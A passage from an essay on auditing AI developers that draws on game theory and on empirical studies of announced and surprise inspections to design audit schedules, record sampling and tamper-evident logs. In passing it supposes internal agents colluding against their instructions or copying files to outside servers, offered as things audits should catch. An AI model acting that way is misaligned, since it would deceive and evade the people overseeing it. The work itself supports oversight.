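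When both reasons matter, the best policy can combine the two designs. After each inspection, the regulator waits through a quiet period with no inspections, then inspects with some fixed probability. If it does not inspect then, it switches to random inspections at the constant rate *m* until the next one occurs. The length of the quiet period determines that probability, because the company must have just enough reason to work on the period's first day.

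The table applies their formulas to the same example. The top row shows a purely random policy and the bottom row a purely fixed one.

| Quiet period | Chance of inspection at its end | Average gap between inspections | Average wait for a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39 months | 39 months |
| 6 months | 21% | 37 months | 38 months |
| 12 months | 57% | 29 months | 32 months |
| 15 months | 83% | 21 months | 21 months |
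| 16.5 months | 100% | 16.5 months | 8 months |

Every schedule in the table gives the company enough reason to work throughout. With schedules further down the table, the regulator pays for more inspections and finds problems sooner. In practice, the regulator could keep two lists of companies. The first would hold recently inspected companies, which it would leave alone until their quiet period ended. It would then inspect some of them and move the rest to the second list. It would inspect companies on the second list at random, regardless of how long they had been there.

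Fixed reviews are best when inspections are cheap relative to the value of information, because the regulator will want frequent reviews anyway, and these are enough to motivate the company. Random inspections are best when inspections are expensive, the company's effort is costly or the effects of that effort wear off very fast. Varas and colleagues also expect fines to favour fixed reviews, because fines motivate the company and let the regulator time its visits to gather information.

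One version of the paper's model assumes that the regulator does not value information for its own sake and that low quality makes bad news, such as an accident, more likely. In that version, bad news often leads to more frequent inspections. The paper also suggests that letting companies self-report improvements after a failed inspection could avoid unnecessary visits, but it does not work out the best policy for that case.

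No one has tested this model on AI developers, so applying it to them is an inference. Some of its assumptions fit them reasonably well. A company that sells AI to cautious businesses cares a great deal about its reputation and very little about fines as low as those in Illinois. Information is highly valuable because a regulator that learned of a serious hazard might prevent a disaster. A developer could also easily make some safeguards look better than they are. Because there are strong reasons for both fixed reviews and random inspections, a mixture seems more sensible than either alone.

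The model also assumes that an inspection reveals everything, but an AI audit may miss most of what a developer hides. In the model, the regulator's uncertainty grows smoothly after an inspection, but with an AI developer it can jump in a day when a new AI system finishes training. A quiet period should probably end early when that happens. The model further assumes that the regulator can bind itself to the policy in advance, which is a separate problem.

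### Work that produces breakthroughs and work that prevents breakdowns

The best schedule also depends on what the company's work achieves. In a project that ends with either a breakthrough or a public breakdown, work brings the breakthrough closer and neglect makes a breakdown more likely. An inspection reveals any past neglect, and a company that fails one loses the project. The regulator wants only to keep the company working, and to do so as cheaply as possible. It does not value the information for its own sake.

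If the work mainly prevents breakdowns, as in guarding a nuclear plant, a neglectful company may have its accident before a distant inspection date arrives, so the inspection does little to deter neglect. A careful company will probably still be running on that date, and the regulator will then have to pay for the inspection. Early inspections deter far more for their cost, and a random schedule always includes some chance of an early one.

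For example, suppose that the deterrent value of inspecting a neglectful company shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2 a year as the date moves further away, because of discounting and the risk of a breakdown. The expected cost of inspecting a careful company shrinks at a rate of only 1 a year. Relative to an inspection today, one that is certain to happen in a year then has a cost of exp(−1), or 0.37, and a deterrent value of exp(−2), or 0.14. For the same expected cost, the regulator could toss a coin between an inspection in six months and one in just over two years, which would raise the deterrent value to 0.19.

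A single coin toss would stop working after six months, though, because a company that had not been inspected by then would know it was safe for another year and a half. A constant random rate avoids this because the chance of an inspection is the same every day.

Fixed inspection dates are better than random ones, however, for work that mainly produces breakthroughs, as when an investor checks on a start-up. A team that does nothing delays its own success, so it will still be drawing its funding when a distant inspection date arrives. A hard-working team may have finished by then, which saves the regulator an inspection. If the two rates in the example are swapped, a certain inspection in one year has a deterrent value of 0.37, while a coin toss between inspecting at nine months and at about 18 months costs the same but has a deterrent value of 0.35.

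Imperfect inspections complicate this. If a company has just passed an inspection, another one the next day is unlikely to reveal anything new, which is a reason to space inspections out. Fixed dates can then be best even for preventing breakdowns if neglect only moderately raises the risk of one. But if a company can remove the traces of neglect by working hard just before an inspection, random dates are better again.

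AI developers do both kinds of work, but most of what a safety auditor checks seems closer to preventing breakdowns. Isolating test environments, monitoring agents and protecting model weights produce no visible result when they succeed. Research on new safeguards is closer to breakthrough work. By analogy, a regulator might set fixed milestones for a safeguard a developer has promised to build, and use random inspections for the safeguards it already has.

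This analogy is weaker if accidents stay private. In the nuclear example, an accident exposes neglect and ends the project, but OpenAI's German wiki incident stayed private for months. A developer that expects to keep its accidents private also expects to still be in business on a distant audit date, so early inspections have less of an advantage over later ones in deterring neglect.

### A few inspections over many periods

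A regulator may have a fixed number of inspections for the year, and the developer can count how many have been used. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves a general version of this problem. An inspector has *m* inspections to spread over *n* periods. In each period, the other side decides whether to violate the rules. A violation succeeds unless there is an inspection in that period, in which case the inspector catches the violator and the game ends.

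In a simple example, a year is divided into two halves, with one inspection. The developer wants to commit one violation, which has a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and −*b* if the developer is caught.

In the second half of the year, a regulator that still has its inspection will use it, so the developer complies. If the regulator has already used it, the developer can violate the rules without being caught and gain 1.

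Now go back to the first half, when the regulator inspects with probability *p*. If the developer violates immediately, it gains 1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses *b* with probability *p*, so it can expect (1 − *p*) − *pb*. If it waits, it gains 1 later only if the regulator uses up the inspection now, so it can expect *p*. The regulator wants to make the better of these two options as unattractive as possible, which it does by making them equal:

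(1 − *p*) − *pb* = *p*, so *p* = 1/(*b* + 2).

In the earlier example of the deterrence condition, the developer gained 10 from successful concealment and lost 40 if caught, so *b* is 4. The regulator should then inspect in the first half with probability 1/6 and otherwise save the inspection for the second half. The developer's expected gain is 1/6 whichever option it chooses. If the regulator published the date, the developer would violate in the other half of the year and gain 1 for certain. Keeping the date secret therefore removes five-sixths of the gain without extra inspections.

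An early inspection is unlikely because an unused inspection continues to deter the developer, whereas once the regulator has used it, the developer faces no further inspection. With four quarters and one inspection, the same formulas give a probability of 1/8 for each of the first three quarters and 5/8 for the last. The developer's expected gain rises to 3/8 because one inspection now covers more time. A second inspection would cut it to 3/38, or about 0.08.

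A regulator usually does not know whether a developer has already broken the rules without being caught. Von Stengel proves that this uncertainty does not matter in his game, because the best probability of inspecting depends only on the penalty and on how many periods and inspections are left. He also shows that if the inspector can commit to these probabilities, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. In the two-period example, the developer would then break the rules only in the second period, and only if the regulator had already used its inspection.

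A regulator should avoid letting a developer know that the year's last audit is over. It could keep some money in reserve for an extra audit, or set the number of audits at random.

The game fits AI hazards that leave no lasting record better than those that do, because its inspections catch only a violation in progress, such as an unrecorded dangerous test run without isolation. An auditor with a year of reliable logs might discover in December a violation from March. A late audit can then still deter early concealment, although it may come too late to prevent the harm.

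### The case for telling developers more

When a regulator keeps its audit plans secret, anything the auditor might examine could be audited. If the regulator has few resources, the chance of an audit in any one area may be too low to deter violations.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses police on a road to explain when a school should tell pupils what is on an exam. It argues that incentives should be concentrated on those who find it costly to act as desired, so pupils who find learning hard should be told exactly what a test requires. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), describes the opposite case, in which keeping police locations secret makes drivers obey the law everywhere because police are abundant or fines are high relative to the benefit from speeding. The 2005 version of that paper adds that announcing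 what will be tested is better when the monitoring technology is inefficient.

Suppose an AI developer has hazards in ten areas and, as in the deterrence example, reports a hazard only if the chance of getting caught is at least 0.2. Suppose also that an audit of an area finds the hazard there 80 per cent of the time.

| Areas the auditor can examine | Chance of getting caught in each area if the choice is secret | Hazards reported if secret | Hazards reported if announced |
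|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 10 | 3 |

If the regulator audits two areas, announcing them is better than choosing them secretly, which deters nothing, but if it audits three, secrecy is much better. A higher penalty would favour secrecy by lowering the threshold of 0.2. A weaker audit would favour an announcement, as long as the audit was still strong enough to deter in the announced areas.

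This is consistent with the finding by Varas and colleagues that fines favour fixed dates, because the two models concern different decisions. The regulator in their model sees the whole company at each inspection and has to decide when to inspect, while the police in Lazear's model cannot cover the whole road and have to decide whether to disclose where they are. An AI regulator has to make both decisions, and it could announce the subject of an audit while keeping the date secret.

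*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) applies a similar idea to groups of people. In its example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain of getting caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random from all 100, nobody is certain of getting caught and the crime rate is one half. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, and half of each kind of citizen has brown eyes, the crime rate falls to a quarter. Although eye colour is unrelated to crime, the division works because concentrating the checks on one group makes the threat strong enough to deter its members.

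Crackdowns work better than policing everyone equally when going from moderate to intense policing deters more crime per officer than going from none to moderate. If most of the deterrence comes from the first few checks, the police should treat everyone the same. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that, in general, the police never need more than two levels of intensity.

People also have to know how intensely the police are checking them, and they must not be able to switch groups. The second condition is a serious problem for AI audits. If a regulator announces a crackdown on one research team, the developer can move a risky project to another team. If the regulator announces a crackdown for the spring, the developer can wait until summer. A regulator could instead choose one company at random for a year of intensive audits, because a company cannot easily turn into another one. But this would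 leave the other companies with little scrutiny, and the total number of violations matters less if a single one could be catastrophic.

In the Belgian speed controls that Eeckhout and colleagues study, the police announce a section of motorway and a six-hour window, but not the direction of traffic they will check or the exact location of the radar. They also keep some equipment for unannounced checks elsewhere. An AI regulator could similarly announce that it would examine internal use of models this year, without revealing which systems or weeks it had chosen.

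*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models whether an auditor should announce how intensively it will audit. It considers a company that has to remove people's data from a trained AI system, a process called machine unlearning. Thorough removal makes the system less accurate, so the company is tempted to do it badly. The auditor chooses how many tests to run, and more tests are more likely to expose poor removal. If the company fails any test, it pays a fine and has to remove the data properly.

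The paper compares keeping the number of tests secret with "disclosed auditing", in which the auditor announces the number before the company decides how thoroughly to remove the data. Disclosed auditing is close to a random schedule because the company learns how intensive the audit will be but not when it will happen.

The auditor always does better by announcing the number of audits. If the number is secret, the company cannot react to changes in it, so the auditor ignores deterrence and chooses whatever number brings in the most fines after costs. An auditor that announces the number can take the company's reaction into account when choosing it.

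In this model, whether disclosure benefits the public depends on how much the auditor values compliance relative to the money left over after paying for tests. If it cares enough about the money, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and compliance gets worse. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger for a regulator that does not keep the fines and that puts safety first.

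Lin and colleagues report that, in simulations, disclosed auditing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 per cent over that of an auditor that ignores how the company will react. This figure does not compare disclosed auditing with a strategic auditor that keeps its plans secret. They calibrated the simulations with a small model for recognising handwritten digits, trained on 1,000 examples. The result about commitment is more relevant to frontier developers than the percentage is.

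### When secrecy helps and when it weakens deterrence

Keeping the audit date secret helps when a developer could briefly improve its conduct or hide evidence before a visit. Keeping secret which records, staff and tests the auditor will choose helps in the same way, provided the auditor has enough resources to credibly threaten to choose any of them. The regulator can still disclose the probability of an audit.

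Hiding the probability is riskier, because deterrence depends on what the developer believes. With the earlier values, an audit that finds a concealed hazard 80 per cent of the time deters concealment if the audit probability is at least 0.25 a year. Suppose the regulator audits with a probability of 0.25 a year but keeps that probability secret, and a new developer at first treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the developer learns only from its own experience, its estimate after *n* years without an audit is 1/(*n* + 2).

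| Years without an audit | Developer's estimate of the audit probability | Estimated chance of getting caught | Does it report the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Yes, just |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | No |

The chance of three years without an audit is 0.75³, or 42 per cent. So after three years, there is a 42 per cent chance that the developer conceals its hazards even though the regulator audits often enough to deter it. If the regulator had published a rule that the developer believed, the developer's estimate of the annual audit probability would have stayed at 0.25, even after several years without an audit.

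In its first two years, however, this developer overestimates the probability, or at least does not underestimate it, and a regulator could exploit that by auditing less than the developer expects. Eeckhout and colleagues note that some criminologists explain police crackdowns as a similar bluff, in which a show of force leads people to overestimate the risk after the police have gone. One of those criminologists warns that the bluff can stop working if it is overused. It would probably stop working quickly on frontier developers, because there are few of them and they share law firms, contractors and former employees.

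A regulator that can audit only very rarely is the most tempted to keep its audit probability secret, because developers who knew it would see that concealment is worth the risk. Secrecy does not make audits more frequent, so such a regulator may do better to concentrate its audits on a few announced subjects, as Lazear's argument suggests, or to ask for larger penalties.

A better reason to keep part of the rule secret is that developers can evade a trigger they know. If unexplained use of 5,000 chips automatically triggers an audit, a developer that knows this number can run a hidden project on 4,900. The regulator could keep the trigger secret and still publish a minimum audit probability that applies to every developer, even when nothing triggers an extra audit. A developer would then know the minimum risk of staying silent, but not how to stay below the threshold.

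## Evidence on announced and unannounced inspections

The theory of audit timing assumes that a company behaves better when it expects an inspection. Economists have tested this in other industries, mostly by finding places where only some businesses could predict an inspection. Their studies also give some idea of whether the improvement lasts after the inspectors leave.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

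The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces limits on soot and other small particles in the air. It estimated in 1993 that a monitoring site costs about $41,000 a year if it measures every day and $21,000 if it measures every sixth day. The EPA lets many sites measure every sixth day to save money, and it publishes the dates a year ahead.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that took measurements every sixth day. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. Zou found no gap near sites that took measurements every day, or near more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day monitor shut down, pollution rose on the days it would have taken measurements and barely changed on the others,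 which suggests that the schedule had reduced pollution only on monitored days.

The 1.6 per cent gap is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But it exceeded 7 per cent when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and it disappeared when the air was well within the standard. People seem to have gamed the schedule mainly when a bad reading would have had the worst consequences for them. If AI developers do the same, a regulator that looks for gaming in a year when they have little at stake may wrongly conclude that there is none.

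Some of the gaming may have come from local governments, which face penalties when their county fails the standard. On monitored days, they were 10 per cent more likely to issue an air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants typically run at about 60 per cent of capacity and can easily shift work to another day. An AI developer that can postpone an experiment by a week has the same flexibility.

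More frequent monitoring nearly closed the gap without any secrecy. At sites that measured every third day, it was below 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou did find signs of gaming at some of them. He is cautious about random dates because technicians have to collect filters by hand and analyse them in a laboratory, and because local officials might pass the dates on to polluters if the EPA drew them at the start of the year.

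### Short warnings in restaurant kitchens

Restaurants can make use of much shorter notice. Casinos, hotels and shopping malls in Las Vegas often contain several restaurants, and a health inspector may check more than one on the same visit. The first restaurant gets no warning, but the others have time to hear that an inspector is in the building. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compared how 1,312 restaurants did when they were inspected first and when they were inspected later in a visit.

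Inspectors gave restaurants 46 per cent more penalty points on average when they inspected them first. The difference fell to 21 per cent when Makofske compared each restaurant only with itself and accounted for the inspector and the time of the visit. In the same comparison, restaurants inspected first had 31 per cent more critical violations, those most directly linked to illness or injury. The effect was concentrated in violations that staff could correct quickly.

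*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) found a smaller effect in Los Angeles County, where surprise inspections detected 7.75 per cent more violations. The county recorded only the date of each inspection, so Makofske could not tell which restaurant was inspected first on days with several inspections. The true effect was therefore probably larger.

In May 2020, because of the pandemic, Maricopa County, Arizona, began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by scheduled video call. Most other kitchens still had unannounced visits. In *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, Makofske (2024) compared 619 kitchens that switched to video with 13,660 that did not.

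An inspector sees less on a video call, which alone could explain a fall in violations found. Makofske therefore looked separately at five rules that staff had to show they were following, for instance by holding a thermometer up to the camera. Inspectors found 53 per cent fewer violations of these rules by video, and the decrease fully reversed when surprise visits resumed. Staff had apparently been fixing the problems just before each call.

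Across all the rules, inspectors found 39 per cent fewer violations by video than before the change, and 25 per cent more than before it at the first surprise visit afterwards. Advance notice seems to have led kitchens to hide violations during the calls and take less care between them. The pandemic may also have been harder on kitchens in hospitals and nursing homes than on the others, which could explain part of the 25 per cent increase.

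Developers in Illinois currently face no surprise audits, so an audit they schedule themselves cannot make them relax in the same way. The 53 per cent fall is more relevant to them. If AI audits worked like the video calls, an audit scheduled by the developer would miss about half of the problems a surprise audit would find, at least among those that staff can fix in a day.

### Hospitals during inspection week

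An unannounced inspection can still give a flattering picture. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, arrives unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stays for a week, according to the health research organisation AcademyHealth. Everyone in the hospital knows from the first day that the inspectors are there.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during the week of an inspection with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after it. The data covered 1,984 hospitals and about 1.7 million admissions under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in the other weeks. Adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points,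 with a confidence interval that almost included zero. In major teaching hospitals the death rate fell further, from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent.

The cause is uncertain. Infections and other measures of patient safety did not change significantly. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that the effect did not seem related to what inspectors check. The researchers suggest that staff were more vigilant because someone was watching.

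The improvement ended with the visit. A visit takes up one week every 18 to 36 months, or about 1 per cent of the time, so even a real reduction in deaths during that week does little for patients over the whole period. For an auditor, what staff do during a visit is weak evidence of what they usually do, even if the visit was unannounced, and records from before the auditor arrived are better evidence.

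### Improvements that last

Workplace inspections seem to have longer effects. California's safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. The inspected firms had about 9 per cent fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment or the firms' survival.

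The US Department of Labor reviewed *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* and rated its evidence of cause and effect as only moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn the firms, so they had to construct their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some say over which of the selected firms they visited.

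*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a federal programme that assigned some inspections at random. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 per cent.

Both studies provide evidence that inspections work, but neither compares announced inspections with surprise ones, so they don't show whether secrecy helps. They do suggest that an inspection's benefits can last after the inspector leaves. One plausible reason is that a guard fitted to a machine stays there, while extra vigilance on a hospital ward wears off. If so, AI audits would have more lasting effects when they lead a developer to rebuild a test environment than when they lead staff to read alerts more carefully.

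### Evidence against random selection

Inspecting firms at random wastes visits if the regulator already has a good idea of who is breaking the rules. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who also ran the auditor experiment in Gujarat, persuaded an Indian environmental regulator to double its inspections at one group of factories (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

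The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose. When it could choose, the regulator inspected half of the factories less than once a year and might inspect the dirtiest ones ten times. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model these choices, and estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. In workplace safety, Johnson and colleagues estimate that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

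These results are about which companies to visit. They do not weaken the case for keeping the date secret, because a regulator can choose a factory on suspicion and still arrive without warning. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI regulator could visit them all, and would use its suspicions to decide which projects and records to examine at each.

However, a new regulator may have little information on which to base its suspicions. Even the Indian regulator had poor information about pollution, according to Duflo and colleagues. Random inspections can provide better information. Levine (2012) told Congress that his team could analyse the Californian inspections "the way scientists analyze a clinical trial", which would have been impossible if inspectors had picked every firm themselves. A regulator that targets most of its audits should therefore keep some of them random,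 partly to learn whether its targeting works.

Some evidence also favours announced visits. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* reports that inspectors cited restaurants less often for certain critical violations after an announced inspection, while citations did not decline at restaurants that had no such inspection. It attributes the improvement to managers taking active control of food safety with the help of announced inspections. This seems to conflict with the results from Maricopa County, but perhaps an announced visit teaches managers what to fix and the threat of a surprise visit makes them keep it fixed. AI developers also make honest mistakes, which an announced audit may be a good way to correct.

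### Surprise visits to nuclear sites and drug factories

Regulators in several industries routinely inspect without notice. Charnock and colleagues give three examples: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons; the US Food and Drug Administration, which inspects food and drug factories; and British food hygiene inspectors. Drug factories are probably the closest parallel to AI developers, because they belong to private companies with valuable trade secrets.

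A country can keep some control over a nuclear inspection even when it does not know the date. Under IAEA rules from 1972, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" within the facilities that the country has declared, and the country's representatives may accompany them. The country must also consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets.

### Obstacles at AI companies

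For AI, Charnock and colleagues describe unannounced assessments as random spot checks. The developer would know the agreed period in which a check could happen, but not the day. They expect spot checks to show evaluators how the company normally operates, rather than what it has prepared for them to see. The checks could also test whether the conclusions of the last planned review still hold, and the possibility of a check might keep the developer careful all year.

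They also see practical difficulties, starting with vetting. A developer has no time to run a background check on an auditor who arrives unannounced, and it has to be sure that the visitor is not an impostor. The developer could approve a list of named auditors in advance, as happens with nuclear inspectors, and the regulator could then send any of them.

Auditors also need secure equipment, system access and supervision. The European Central Bank requires the banks it inspects to provide a lockable room and read-only access to their systems. An AI developer could similarly keep a room and a few company laptops ready, although it would have to pay for them even if no auditors came.

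Staff would have to be available at short notice, and some might be on holiday or dealing with an emergency. This matters less if the auditor copies the relevant records on the first day and interviews staff later in the week. The developer could coach its staff in the meantime, but it could no longer change the records.

Interrupted training runs could be the most expensive problem with unannounced inspections. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer might have to pause or modify a large run to accommodate a surprise visit. But an auditor can read logs or test a saved copy of the model without stopping the run. The rules could let the developer postpone any test that would interfere with a live run, as long as it preserved the evidence until then.

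Developers may refuse surprise visits while assessments are voluntary. An evaluator who insisted on them might get no access at all, which is worse than an announced assessment. This obstacle would disappear only if a law gave auditors the right to arrive without notice.

Finally, surprise adds little if the developer could not have altered the evidence in time even with notice. This is consistent with the Las Vegas restaurant inspections, where the effect of surprise came mostly from violations that staff could correct quickly. The table shows how the same reasoning applies to AI audits.

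| What the auditor checks | What a developer could do with a week's notice | Value of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Whether staff monitor agents and read the alerts | Switch on the monitoring and clear the backlog | High |
| What internal agents have permission to do | Withdraw permissions and restore them later | High |
| Which experiments are running | Stop or postpone the risky ones | High |
| What staff say in interviews | Agree on answers | Moderate |
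| What a trained model can do | Very little, if the auditor can confirm which model it is | Low |
| Past activity in logs that nobody can edit | Nothing | None |

The last row suggests that logs nobody can edit could be an alternative to surprise visits, because the developer would gain nothing from knowing the audit date.

### Resident auditors and random records

An auditor who works at the developer every day does not need to arrive unannounced. Several American regulators already use resident inspectors, according to Charnock and colleagues. At least two inspectors work at every nuclear power plant, and bank examiners are permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Slaughterhouses cannot operate without an inspector present. The developer vets a resident auditor only once and cannot predict which records the auditor will read.

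Suppose 1 in 1,000 records of agents' activity shows a particular problem, and the auditor picks records at random and always recognises the problem when it appears. As with repeated audits, the chances of a miss multiply, so the chance that none of 3,000 records shows the problem is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The auditor therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

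If a share *p* of the records shows the problem, a sample of *n* records contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor needs about 3/*p* records, or 3,000 if 0.1 per cent of records show the problem. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 3,000 are enough whether the developer has one million or one hundred million.

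| Share of records showing the problem | Chance of finding it in 300 records | In 3,000 records | In 30,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A resident auditor can spread this work over time. By checking 100 new records each working day, the auditor would find a problem that appears in 1 record in 1,000 after ten working days on average, and within 30 working days in 95 per cent of cases. A fixed annual audit would find it after six months on average.

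Recognising a problem may be harder than sampling a record that contains it. If the auditor notices it in only half the records that contain it, checking 3,000 records gives a 78 per cent chance of finding it, and getting back to 95 per cent takes about 6,000. Some problems also can't be seen in any single record. For example, if several agents are working together against their instructions, each one's record might look harmless by itself.

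Reading 3,000 records would take one person about six weeks at five minutes each, and many of the records in the OpenAI investigation were far too long to read in five minutes. Charnock and colleagues describe one method in which AI models grade large numbers of records while people check a smaller sample. People should also check some of the records that the models passed, to find out what the models miss.

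The auditor can also combine random sampling with targeting without much reducing the chance of finding a problem. Suppose the auditor suspects one project and takes 300 of the 3,000 sampled records from it. If the problem appears in 1 in 100 of that project's records, those 300 give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the suspicion is wrong, the other 2,700 still give a 93 per cent chance.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single catastrophic event. If one record in 10 million shows a break-in, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. To find such events, auditors need automated searches, incident reports and employees who are willing to talk.

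Those employees may behave differently with an auditor in the building. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. The hospital study suggests that staff may also take more care while someone is watching, but it covered only week-long visits, and people may well get used to a permanent auditor.

Sampling does have a security advantage for the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that the environments in which a company trains its models are commercially sensitive mainly in bulk. A random selection would give away much less than a full copy.

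### What record-keeping has to provide

An auditor can sample only records that exist and are on the list. If a problem affects 1 record in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. If the developer leaves nine in ten of the affected records off the list, the problem appears in only about 1 record in 10,000, and the chance falls to 26 per cent. Omissions can also be accidental. For instance, a list based on the label that Anthropic's monitoring relied on would have left out every record without that label.

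The developer has to log every run of every internal agent, including failed and cancelled runs. To test whether it does, the auditor could start some agent tasks without telling the people who keep the logs, then check that each one appears. If the auditor starts 60 tasks and all of them appear, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in 20 is missing. This works only if nobody can tell the auditor's tasks from ordinary ones.

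The auditor should draw the sample only after the developer has handed over a complete list of record numbers. If the developer learns which numbers will be sampled before it hands over the list, it can remove or rewrite the awkward records. If it chooses the sample itself, as OpenAI did with the first 285 records it gave to its investigators, the 95 per cent figure no longer applies.

Nobody should be able to change a record later without being noticed. A common technique is to compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's records, which changes if anyone alters even one character. If the auditor keeps the fingerprints, the developer can keep the records and the auditor can still detect any later edit. The auditor can't use a fingerprint to detect a record that was false from the start, so the logging software should write the records automatically, and the agents it monitors should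 have no access to it.

The rules also have to define what counts as one record. A developer that split every harmless run into ten short records would make harmful records almost ten times as rare in the list, which would again cut the chance of finding one from 95 to 26 per cent. Counting each task as one record, however long it is, would prevent this.

Each record should include the agent's instructions, its permissions, the tools it used and what it did. Without this context, an auditor who sees that an agent copied a file to an outside server cannot tell whether anyone had allowed it to. The developer would also have to keep the records until the auditor has had time to sample them and follow up, which for an annual audit means well over a year.

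## Whether a promise to audit is believable

If a regulator promises enough audits to deter concealment and developers believe it, they will report their hazards. An audit would then cost money and find nothing new, so the regulator would rather spend the money on something else. Developers can predict this, and a developer that expects the regulator to skip the audit has little reason to report.

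Regulators have difficulty with commitment, which means binding themselves in advance to an audit plan they may later prefer not to carry out. Every comparison of audit schedules that treats the audit probability as fixed assumes that the regulator can commit.

### The inspection game without commitment

The developer from the deterrence condition gains 10 from successful concealment and loses 40 if caught, and an audit finds a concealed hazard 80 per cent of the time. In this example, the regulator also chooses whether to audit. Each audit costs it 1, and each concealed hazard it finds is worth 25 because finding it prevents that much harm. Each side decides without seeing the other's choice.

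The developer and the regulator cannot both settle on a fixed choice. If the developer always reports, the regulator stops auditing. The developer then conceals, and the regulator wants to audit again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes this cycle and gives the game's only equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random, so some inspection and some rule-breaking always occur.

In that equilibrium, each side's probability leaves the other side indifferent. For the developer, that happens at an audit probability *q* of 0.25, the minimum that deters concealment. If the developer conceals with probability *x*, an audit is worth

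*x* × 0.8 × 25 − 1 = 20*x* − 1

to the regulator, which is zero at *x* = 0.05. The regulator therefore audits a quarter of the time, and the developer conceals its hazard 5 per cent of the time. One audit in 25 finds something, so the regulator spends 25 on audits for each finding, exactly what the finding is worth.

The regulator spends an average of 0.25 per period on audits, and hazards that stay hidden do harm of 1, for a total of 1.25. If the regulator could commit to auditing with a probability slightly above 0.25, it would eliminate the 5 per cent, and the total would fall to just over 0.25. It would audit about as often, but developers would know that it would not stop after a good record.

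The inspector in von Stengel's model, which has a limited number of inspections, gains in the same way by committing to the random schedule it would have used anyway. This advantage is called "inspector leadership" and goes back to work by Michael Maschler in 1966.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital does better by committing to a random strategy that employees can learn than it does in any equilibrium without commitment. The paper also borrows the computer security principle that a protective mechanism should work even when the adversary knows how it operates.

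### Why a larger penalty may not reduce concealment

If the loss from being caught rises from 40 to 90, the developer is indifferent when *q* × 0.8 × 100 = 10, so the audit probability halves to 0.125. Concealment stays at 5 per cent.

The 5 per cent concealment rate depends on the cost of an audit, its quality and the value of a finding to the regulator, but not on the developer's penalty. If a larger penalty pushed concealment below 5 per cent, audits would no longer be worth their cost and the regulator would stop doing them. Developers would then conceal more. A larger penalty therefore saves the regulator money on audits without making developers more honest, and with fewer audits, more of the concealed hazards stay hidden.

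| Change to the original game | Audit probability | Concealment probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 5% |
| Loss from being caught rises from 40 to 90 | 0.125 | 5% |
| Cost of an audit falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Value of a finding rises from 25 to 50 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Detection probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |

Without commitment, giving the regulator more reason to audit reduces concealment, while giving the developer more reason to fear being caught reduces auditing. If the regulator can commit to an audit rate, the larger penalty lets it promise just over half as many audits as before and still face no concealment.

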